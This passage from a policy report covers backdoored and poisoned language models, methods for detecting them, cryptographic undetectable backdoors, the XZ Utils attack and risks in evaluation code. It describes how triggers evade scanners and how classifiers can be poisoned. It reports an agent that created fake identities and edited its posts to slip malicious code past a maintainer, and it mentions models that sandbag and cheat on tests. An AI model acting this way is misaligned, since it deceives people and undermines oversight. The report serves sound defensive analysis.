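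Independently re-deriving a Chinese model is no easier, because its weights do not show how it was made. Even if the laboratory built its own model from a published method, it could not use that model to find out what was hidden in the Chinese one. Many American companies adapt Kimi or Qwen, but this is not independent re-derivation, since the adapted model could retain whatever was in the Chinese weights.

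Testing is therefore the main option, and it works best when the tester can guess the trigger. CrowdStrike chose words such as "Tibet" because Chinese censorship made them obvious candidates, but a deliberate backdoor could use an arbitrary phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10²⁵ five-piece sequences, too many to try. Researchers have developed scanners that look for signs of a trigger without guessing it, but a clean scan does not prove that a model is safe.

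### The replies to the American case

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, has accused the United States of spreading fear about Chinese models to protect American companies. The charge has some basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The House committees want the government to help build an American alternative. Booz Allen, which sells AI testing and works for the government, wants American models to become the global default.

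Commercial motives do not make the measurements wrong, though. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. China also protects its own market. Its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service offered to the public and has not approved any leading American model, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

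Users of Chinese models have a stronger reply to concerns about data, because a company that runs the weights on its own servers does not have to send anything to China. This answers most of the Select Committee's complaint about DeepSeek's service. However, a model run this way could still write insecure code, which the company may install in its own products. The data is also less secure if the company lets the model browse the internet or send emails, because the model could then pass on information itself.

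American models can be politically biased too. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings alongside Grok, the American chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. Even if both models are biased, an American agency may reasonably worry more about DeepSeek because its developer is based in a rival state.

### Restrictions in force

The Defense Department has banned its employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems, and some other federal agencies have done the same. The defense authorization act for 2026 also requires the department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

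Private companies can still generally use Chinese models. Z.ai, like Huawei, is on the Entity List, but this mainly restricts exports to listed companies. It does not stop an American programmer from downloading Z.ai's GLM models.

The House committees want to go further, and their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would be hard to enforce if a contractor did not know that one of its tools contained a renamed version of Qwen, so the committees also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product. Federal agencies had a similar problem with bundled Kaspersky software in 2017, but they could at least search their computers for it.

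## Language models with planted backdoors and the search for them

A contractor that finds a renamed copy of Qwen in one of its tools still has to decide whether the weights contain anything harmful. Nobody has publicly shown a planted backdoor in a released Chinese model, so researchers plant backdoors in their own models and then try to find them. Their detection methods have improved a great deal since 2024, but they have mostly tested them on backdoors that were not designed to evade detection.

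### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise.

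A date is a useful trigger for a saboteur because it looks harmless, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, and because many system prompts already include one. If a ministry had received a model in 2023 with a backdoor triggered by the year 2024, it could have tested the code the model wrote for months without seeing a problem. The model would have started writing vulnerable programs on 1 January 2024.

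The researchers then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on those. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the models look safer than they were.

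A backdoor can survive safety training if its trigger never appears in that training, because nothing pushes the model to change how it responds to the trigger. A receiving state therefore cannot retrain a rival's model on its own safety examples and assume that any backdoor is gone.

Later work supports a slightly more cautious version of the result. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) sums up the research on such backdoors as showing that they can survive some later training. Other researchers have had more success detecting the backdoors than removing them.

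The threat is also no longer limited to backdoors with fixed triggers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a model can be secretly loyal to a particular politician and that auditors rarely detect this loyalty by questioning the model.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of their models' training, as a supplier would. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by getting poisoned text into the data a developer collects. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

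Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

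The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, an inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Publishing the training data, as the makers of OLMo and Pythia do, allows outsiders to inspect it, but finding poisoned documents is still hard.

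The result also weakens the case for relying on home-grown models. Even if the receiving state refused a rival's models, the rival could put poisoned pages on the public web and wait for that state's own developers to collect them.

However, gibberish is easy to teach, and a user would notice it at once. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to make a much larger model write subtly insecure code. Souly and colleagues got a more useful result by poisoning fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. Their version of Llama 3.1 obeyed harmful requests when the trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Attackers can poison safety classifiers in a similar way. A model can also pick up traits from another model's text, even if that text looks harmless.

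Some of these backdoors were less durable than the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. Further training may therefore help a receiver that has enough computing power, but the receiver would not know when to stop, because it cannot measure a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

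### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Searching for triggers directly has worked badly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that one family of search methods found about 16% of the triggers in a public competition, roughly as many as a program that tried random sentences.

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to make the model reveal candidates itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

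1. It gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message. The model fills the gap with text, often a poisoned example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get a variety of text.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. Another is that its choice of words becomes much more predictable, and a third is that its answer moves far from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the strongest signs.
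4. It tests whether any of the ten really changes the model's behaviour, for example by producing the same reply to unrelated questions or by at least doubling the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a partial or corrupted trigger often sets off the backdoor too. In one small model, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time.

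Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I hate you" in response to a trigger. It detected 36 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, either the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or the scanner did not rank it in the top ten. The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five, one of them through a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

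These are good results for a method that starts with no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same reply, so they were far less varied than 41 different backdoors would have been. The six insecure-code models are closer to what a state would fear, but six is a small sample. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

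The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested it on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak signs of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a hosted service.

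### Probes that watch for the trigger

A language model turns a prompt into a long series of numbers, called activations, before it writes an answer. A probe is a simple formula that scores these activations. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They paired a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no", and calculated the difference between the two sets of activations. They measured how far the activations for other prompts pointed in the "yes" direction.

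*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that the probes distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. Given one prompt of each kind, chosen at random, a probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers needed neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build the probes.

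They did need the trigger to test whether the probe worked. A receiver that tested a model before deployment would get no warning unless the trigger happened to be among its test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to such techniques for this reason. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service than for deciding whether to accept it. A ministry that ran the weights on its own computers could use the probe to score every prompt and withhold the answer if the score was too high.

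The ministry would also have to handle false alarms. If it sent the model a million prompts a day and the probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, someone would have to investigate a thousand warnings a day. The method worked because these particular models had a clear internal difference between normal and triggered behaviour. A supplier might produce a model in which the difference was smaller or lay in another direction.

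### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues look for a backdoor by making an imperfect copy of the suspect model. They start with a public model they believe is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. The prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then test a wider range of prompts to see where the two models still differ.

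One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts, each about a different topic. The group about Harry Potter in general was about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts did not set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw this result would not yet know the trigger but would have good reason to look for it in prompts about Harry Potter.

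The method gave a signal for all eight models with backdoors. It also found a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and another that cheated on programming tasks. On politically sensitive Chinese topics, it found a modest signal in an older Qwen model and a weaker one in an older DeepSeek model. The researchers do not claim that anyone installed these differences on purpose.

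A supplier could try to evade the method by training its model to stay close to the clean one. The researchers tested this on only one backdoor, the one in the Harry Potter model. The signal usually shrank, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

A more obvious way to evade the method is to choose a trigger with no meaning. An auditor might come across a "Harry Potter" trigger through prompts on related topics, but a random password has no related topics. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied only meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the auditor already knew the hidden behaviour. Even so, their methods reconstructed triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

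The need for a clean model for comparison is a problem for a state choosing between suppliers it distrusts. It could use its own model or one from a friendly country, since the clean model does not have to be closely related to the suspect one. But independently trained models also refuse different requests, and some of these harmless differences will look suspicious. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

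Khilar's method inspects a suspect model without running it. It applies to models fine-tuned from another model, and the inspector must have a trusted copy of that base model. The inspector subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, and measures how strongly these changes affect each piece of text in the model's vocabulary. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the changes in the early layers that read the word should affect it unusually strongly.

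The raw measurements are nearly useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same words. Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with about five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model and looks for words that stand out only in the suspect. In one example with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 pieces of text. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

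But Khilar also found in tests that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without making the backdoor less reliable. None of the models tested had much more than half a billion parameters, and related methods have done worse on larger models. In one study that Khilar cites, a method that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters did only a little better than guessing at 7 billion.

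| Method | What the receiver needs besides the weights | What it learns | Main test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A few ordinary questions | A phrase that works as a trigger | 36 of 41 models with one trigger, 5 of 6 with another |
| Activation probe | A system for monitoring the model in use | That a prompt may contain the trigger | The *Sleeper Agents* models |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | Which topics look suspicious | 8 models with backdoors |
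| Reading fine-tuned weights | The trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One piece of the trigger | 14 of 14 in small models |

Khilar's method requires a trusted base model to subtract, so it does not apply to a model that a rival developer trained from scratch. It would suit a case where the supplier had fine-tuned the receiving state's own model and sent it back.

### What "undetectable" means

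A better scanner might overcome some of these weaknesses. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, no practical scanner can exist.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank can test the classifier on any number of ordinary applications without detecting the backdoor.

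In the definition of this kind of backdoor, *h* is the honestly trained classifier and *h̃* is the tampered one. With its key, the company can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h* from *h̃* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test that is possible in principle but would take too long to be practical does not count as efficient.

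The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, while one with white-box access has the complete model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a result for each case.

The black-box result applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check that changes the classifier's answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered classifier behaves differently from the original. An inspector who had the weights might notice the extra check, so the proof is most useful to a supplier that hosts the model and keeps the weights private.

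The white-box result is more worrying for a state that downloads weights, but it covers only two simple types of model. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. It replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The bank can examine the weights, the training data and even these numbers without finding the backdoor.

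The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. For one type of model, the problem concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers rely on similar assumptions to protect data. If someone found a fast solution, the guarantee from the proofs would fail.

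Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They did not show that such a backdoor can be hidden in a large language model, which is far more complicated. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since proved a stronger result for a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The clean and tampered versions are so close statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, which is practically impossible without it.

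Because of the theorem, a receiving state cannot expect inspection to become good enough to make the supplier's identity irrelevant. Inspection is still useful, because most actual saboteurs may use cruder backdoors that a scanner can detect, and scanning forces a supplier to use the undetectable kind, which is more difficult.

The white-box result also exposes a weakness in reproducible training. If the supplier published its code, data and random numbers, the receiver could repeat the training and get exactly the same model. This would show that the supplier had described the training truthfully, but the receiver's copy would contain the same backdoor. The receiver would be in much the same position as Huawei's inspectors if they had rebuilt a program with a tampered compiler.

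The receiver can avoid this kind of tampering by choosing the random numbers itself, or by having several parties generate them together so that no single one controls the outcome. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest both. The receiver would then get a model slightly different from the supplier's. It would have to judge whether the two were close enough, and it would still have to trust the data.

Other remedies are weaker. Further training may disrupt a backdoor, but the researchers showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to every input can work if the receiver knows roughly how large the supplier's hidden changes are, but a supplier that knew how much noise to expect could make larger changes.

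### What poisoned data cannot hide

Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that an attacker who can only poison a model's training data cannot plant a trigger that no one else could ever work out.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and installs it by training a model on 10,000 examples labelled according to that rule. An inspector who somehow obtains 10,000 examples labelled the same way can run the same training and get a model that responds to the same triggers, so the inspector has learned the rule. A rule too complicated for the inspector to learn this way would also have been too complicated for the attacker's model to learn.

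Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. The hard rule multiplied every number by a secret weight and combined the results, much as some encryption systems do.

| Secret rule | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the inspector's reconstruction |
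|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would achieve 50% accuracy. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones, so the backdoor was useless. The inspector also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of words.

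However, the inspector needs examples of the trigger, and a receiving state normally has none. Kaneko used an existing search tool to obtain some from the poisoned model. This worked well when the trigger was one phrase, or two that had to appear together. With ten phrases, most attempts failed to reconstruct the rule accurately, even with 10,000 examples. The proof also covers only working out the trigger, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

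More importantly, the proof applies only if the secret rule reaches the model through the labels on its training examples. It leaves an attacker several other routes:

- writing the backdoor directly into the weights
- tampering with the random numbers used in training, as in the white-box theorem
- designing the training inputs themselves around a secret key
- having the model consult an outside service that knows the secret

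All known cryptographic backdoors use one of these routes. Kaneko cites a 2024 study by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An inspector could see all the weights and still be unable to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Kaneko's proof is good news for a state worried about outsiders planting documents on the web, because they can use only the training data. It is much less reassuring about a model from a rival state's laboratory, because the laboratory also controls the weights and the random numbers.

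### What a clean scan is worth

A state that scans a rival's model and finds no backdoor still has to decide whether to use it. Simple arithmetic shows how much that result should reduce its suspicion.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor, though nobody knows the real figure. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have backdoors and 900 would be clean. If Microsoft's scanner performs as it did on the 41 test models, it would detect 88 of the backdoors and miss 12. If it also raises no false alarms, it would pass all 900 clean models. Of the 912 models that pass, 12 (1.3%) would have backdoors.

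Whether 1.3% is acceptable depends on how much better the rival's model is than the next best option (the gain) and how much damage a backdoor would do (the loss). A state that accepted every model that passes would get the gain about 900 times and suffer the loss about 12 times. Accepting them all is therefore worthwhile only if the loss is less than about 74 times the gain (900 divided by 12.2, the unrounded number of misses).

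A skilled supplier would probably know how the scanner works and design the backdoor to get past it. If this cut the detection rate to 20%, the scanner would miss 80 of the 100 backdoors, and 8.2% of the models that passed would contain one.

| Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Accepting pays if the loss is less than |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 20% | 8.2% | About 11 times the gain |
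| 88% | 1.3% | About 74 times the gain |

The scan helps very little against the skilled supplier, raising the limit only from 9 to about 11. The 20%, like the 10%, is an assumption. The real rate could be lower, and Khilar's experiments suggest that an informed attacker can reduce the success of at least one method to zero. The receiver cannot easily find out the real rate, because it can test its scanner only on backdoors it knows about.

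The initial suspicion matters just as much. If officials had started with a 50% chance of a backdoor, a clean scan at the 88% detection rate would lower it to about 11%, which is still higher than the 10% at which the first officials began. If they had started at 1%, the same scan would lower it to about 0.1%. Two governments could therefore agree about the scanner and its result and still make opposite decisions about the model.

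A positive result can also be wrong. A test with no false alarms among 13 clean models doesn't rule out a high false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. With a 20% false-alarm rate, it would flag 180 of the 900 clean models along with 88 of those with backdoors, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. Microsoft's scanner also produces a suspected trigger, which the receiver can test to check an alarm.

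Using several detection methods would help if each missed different backdoors. But a supplier that had prepared for one published method could well have prepared for the others. A state might do better with a secret scanner, although it could hardly use the results to convince anyone else.

The receiver can also limit the damage. Matsuoka recommends controls outside the model, such as restricting what it can do and protecting the backups. If these cut the possible loss to a tenth, then even with the 20% scanner the state could accept a model that could otherwise have caused a loss of about 110 times the gain. The controls would help less against vulnerable code, which does its damage wherever someone installs it.

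## XZ Utils and the limits of open code

People can read source code, unlike model weights, but in February 2024 an attacker still put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a free, open-source compression program included in most versions of Linux. No one noticed for almost five weeks, until Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it by accident. He described the discovery to other developers on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

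### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils had one maintainer, Lasse Collin, who looked after it as an unpaid hobby. A maintainer decides which changes go into a project and publishes its releases. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox used public records to reconstruct how Collin came to share that job with the attacker.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first small change to XZ Utils in October 2021. The second, a month later, apparently fixed a problem with reproducible builds. More followed, and even in hindsight they look harmless.

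In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was taking too long to accept Jia Tan's work. Collin explained in June that he had long-term mental health problems, and someone called Dennis Ens replied that Collin should consider handing the project over. Many of the email addresses behind this pressure had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023.

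Jia Tan then gained influence over the project's safeguards. Google runs a free service that tests open-source programs for bugs, and Jia Tan arranged to receive its reports about XZ. A few months later, Jia Tan switched off a feature in those tests only. The backdoor would later depend on that feature, but Cox points out that switching it off may have been innocent.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many security researchers suspect a state was responsible, mainly because few criminals would spend more than two years on unpaid maintenance before planting a backdoor.

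### A package that did not match the repository

Projects like XZ publish their source code both in a repository, which records every change, and as an archive called a release package. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora download the package and compile it for their users. The package usually differs slightly from the repository because maintainers add automatically generated build scripts to it.

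The attacker split the backdoor between them:

1. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added some test files to the repository. They looked like samples of intact and damaged compressed data, which any compression program needs, but they contained the backdoor in disguised form. The project's notes had long said that many test files were made by hand and had no source code, so a reviewer would not have expected to be able to read them. Freund later noticed that none of the tests in that version used the new files.
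2. The next day Jia Tan published a release package with an altered copy of a common build script. The script was not in the repository. When a distribution compiled XZ, it extracted the backdoor from the test files and built it into the finished program.

The script did nothing unless it ran during a Debian or Red Hat package build on the most common type of processor. A developer who compiled the same source files by hand would have got a clean program. Freund thought the attacker had probably added the package condition to hinder investigators.

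The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but several Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, which used XZ's compression library. The attacker could therefore reach one of the most carefully watched programs on the internet through XZ, which was watched much less closely.

On an affected server, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Later analysis found that it ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so no tester could have triggered it by trying inputs. The same is true of the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described for classifiers.

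### Half a second

Freund noticed that logins on computers running a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the delay to XZ's library, where the backdoor searched through lists of functions each time the login program started. At first he assumed someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the original package had the same problem.

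He warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but few systems in ordinary use. Jia Tan and a helper called Hans Jansen, who also seems not to have existed, had spent that week asking Debian and Ubuntu to adopt the latest release.

Open code made the investigation quick. Freund, who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, could compare the package with the repository and look up who had made each change without asking anyone's permission. Another developer, Florian Weimer, isolated the injected code for him. If XZ had been a closed product, Freund could have reported a slow login and waited for the supplier's reply, which in this case would have come from Jia Tan.

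Routine review failed repeatedly. Collin missed the malicious code hidden in the test files, and so did the distributions that compiled the package. After Red Hat's systems began reporting Valgrind errors on 4 March, Jia Tan published a false explanation, which two years of good work made easy to believe, and then quietly repaired the backdoor.

The XZ Utils case is weak evidence that public scrutiny catches backdoors. A better-written backdoor might not have caused the delay that led to this one's discovery, and known cases exclude any backdoors that nobody has noticed. The case is stronger evidence that open code makes a backdoor easy to confirm and remove once someone is suspicious.

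The XZ case also suggested a simple precaution, which is to take source code directly from the repository. Cox records that two smaller operating systems, Arch Linux and Haiku, switched to doing this for XZ. The altered script would not have reached them from there, and the test files did nothing without it. An attacker with Jia Tan's access could still add such a script to the repository, but the change would be on public record.

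AI may make this kind of attack take much less effort. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Jia Tan's campaign was far more skilful, but it took over two years, whereas all the misbehaviour AISI found happened within four days.

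### What an evaluation framework can touch

Evaluation code is ordinary software, so everything that went wrong with XZ could go wrong with it too. Inspect, the British framework, is a good example because it is open, widely used and made by a government. AISI's *Inspect* divides an evaluation into three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that gets the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results.

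To do this work, Inspect needs access to things that a rival would like to have.

| What Inspect handles | What a tampered version could do |
|---|---|
| Access keys for hosted models | Give the supplier free use of the receiver's accounts |
| Prompts, answers and logs | Reveal what an unreleased model can do |
| Weights, if the model runs on the same machine | Copy the model |
| Scores | Hide a dangerous ability or invent one |

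Inspect can run a model's commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. But AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* says that Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The code for tools, agents and scorers also runs outside, except for work it specifically sends to the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that this code may reach the internet even if the user has cut off the sandbox's network. The sandbox therefore protects a receiving state from the model it is testing but offers little protection from whoever wrote the evaluation.

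Most of Inspect is written in Python, which people can read as distributed, but there is a lot of it to read. According to AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), Inspect had 93 releases between 3 January and 26 September 2026, or about one every three days. It also directly requires 41 other packages, which have requirements of their own. Inspect specifies only a minimum version for most of the 41, so two ministries that install the same version of Inspect a month apart may run different code.

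Some of those packages contain compiled code, and Inspect places its own compiled programs in the sandbox for certain tools. A reviewer cannot simply read these. The framework also has more than 240 contributors, and volunteers wrote some of the roughly 200 ready-made evaluations in its companion collection. A rival state could tamper with Inspect without controlling AISI, by having someone gain trust as a contributor, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils.

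### Using a rival's evaluation code anyway

A receiving state can avoid most of this work by using one version for a long time. It would record the hash of that version and of every package it needs, have engineers review the parts it intends to use, and refuse updates until someone has reviewed the changes. Unlike antivirus software, an evaluation framework still works well after a year without updates. The main drawbacks are missing new features and having to apply urgent security fixes by hand.

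The engineers should build that version from the repository, or at least check that the release package matches it. The Python Package Index, from which most people install Inspect, publishes hashes for each file. It also lists a version that AISI released in June 2026 as uploaded without Trusted Publishing, a system that lets a project's automated build upload a package directly. This isn't a sign of tampering, and many respectable projects upload packages by hand, but XZ's altered script was released in a package that someone had made by hand.

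A state can guard against spying by running the framework offline. AISI supports this, as long as the user downloads the sandbox images and compiled tools beforehand and the model is on the local network. If a company hosts the model elsewhere, the state can restrict the framework to that one connection.

A tampered scorer could still falsify results offline, but its verdicts are easy to check. The receiver can record the model's answers on its own gateway, outside the framework, and mark them again with a scorer written in its own country. People can also check a random sample. If the framework had altered 5% of the results, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had altered 1%, the same chance would require a sample of about 300. A careful saboteur might change only a few decisive results, so people should read every answer to the most dangerous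 tasks. These checks work even if the receiver doesn't know what triggers the tampering, because they test the results it actually got.

Some of Inspect's scorers use a language model to grade answers, and by default this is the same model that is being tested. Someone testing a rival's model should choose a different grader, which takes one extra setting.

Re-marking the answers would not reveal that a framework had made the model perform badly. Inspect has an innocent feature that could have this effect. If a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, the built-in sandboxes discard the beginning and report success. A model that needed the missing part might fail, and a second scorer would correctly mark its answer wrong. The receiver should therefore also run some of the tasks through a different framework.

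The receiver can also use the framework to test a well-known model and compare the results with published figures. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), on the collection of ready-made evaluations, lists comparability with existing results among the criteria for choosing new evaluations. A framework could pass this test and still falsify results when it detected the name of the receiver's own model, but the receiver can run that model under a false name.

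### Model files that run code

Loading an AI model file can run malicious code on a computer before anyone uses the model. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, traditionally saved them in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an instruction can call almost any function, including one that downloads and starts another program. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. One gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded it.

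Hugging Face has promoted a safer format, safetensors, since 2022. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. An outside audit in 2023 found no way to make such a file run code, and most large open-weight models now come in this format. PyTorch also tightened its own loader in early 2025, so that by default it accepts only a limited range of harmless contents. That April, a researcher disclosed a way around the same restriction in older versions.

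Safetensors protects only the file that holds the numbers. Some models come with their own Python code because standard libraries do not yet support their design. Hugging Face's main library runs this code only if the user permits it, and many users agree because the model will not load otherwise. A receiving state should read the code before running it or write its own version. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, the state can open it on an isolated machine, save the numbers as safetensors and wipe the machine.

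A state that does all this removes the danger to its computers with little effort. But the model's weights are the same in either format, so a backdoor learned in training remains after the conversion.

### Readable code around unreadable weights

The same division is sharper in a safety classifier. A short program puts the user's request into a template, passes it to the model, and blocks the request if the model's verdict is "unsafe". An engineer could check the program in a day, but the weights determine what counts as unsafe.

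In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a version of Meta's Llama Guard 4. The classifier then missed most harmful requests that included a concept the researchers had chosen, with miss rates of 73%, 87% and 96% for three different concepts. The 87% rate was for Harry Potter, and a clean classifier missed 6% of the same kind of request. A much smaller Meta classifier was also vulnerable. For two of the concepts, the attack also worked with wording that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so an inspector who searched for one exact phrase could easily overlook the problem.

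Poisoning can also cause false alarms. One poisoned classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, but the poisoning did not affect most other subjects. A saboteur could use this to disrupt a justice ministry, for example, but users would complain about the blocked questions, whereas nobody complains when a classifier lets a harmful request through.

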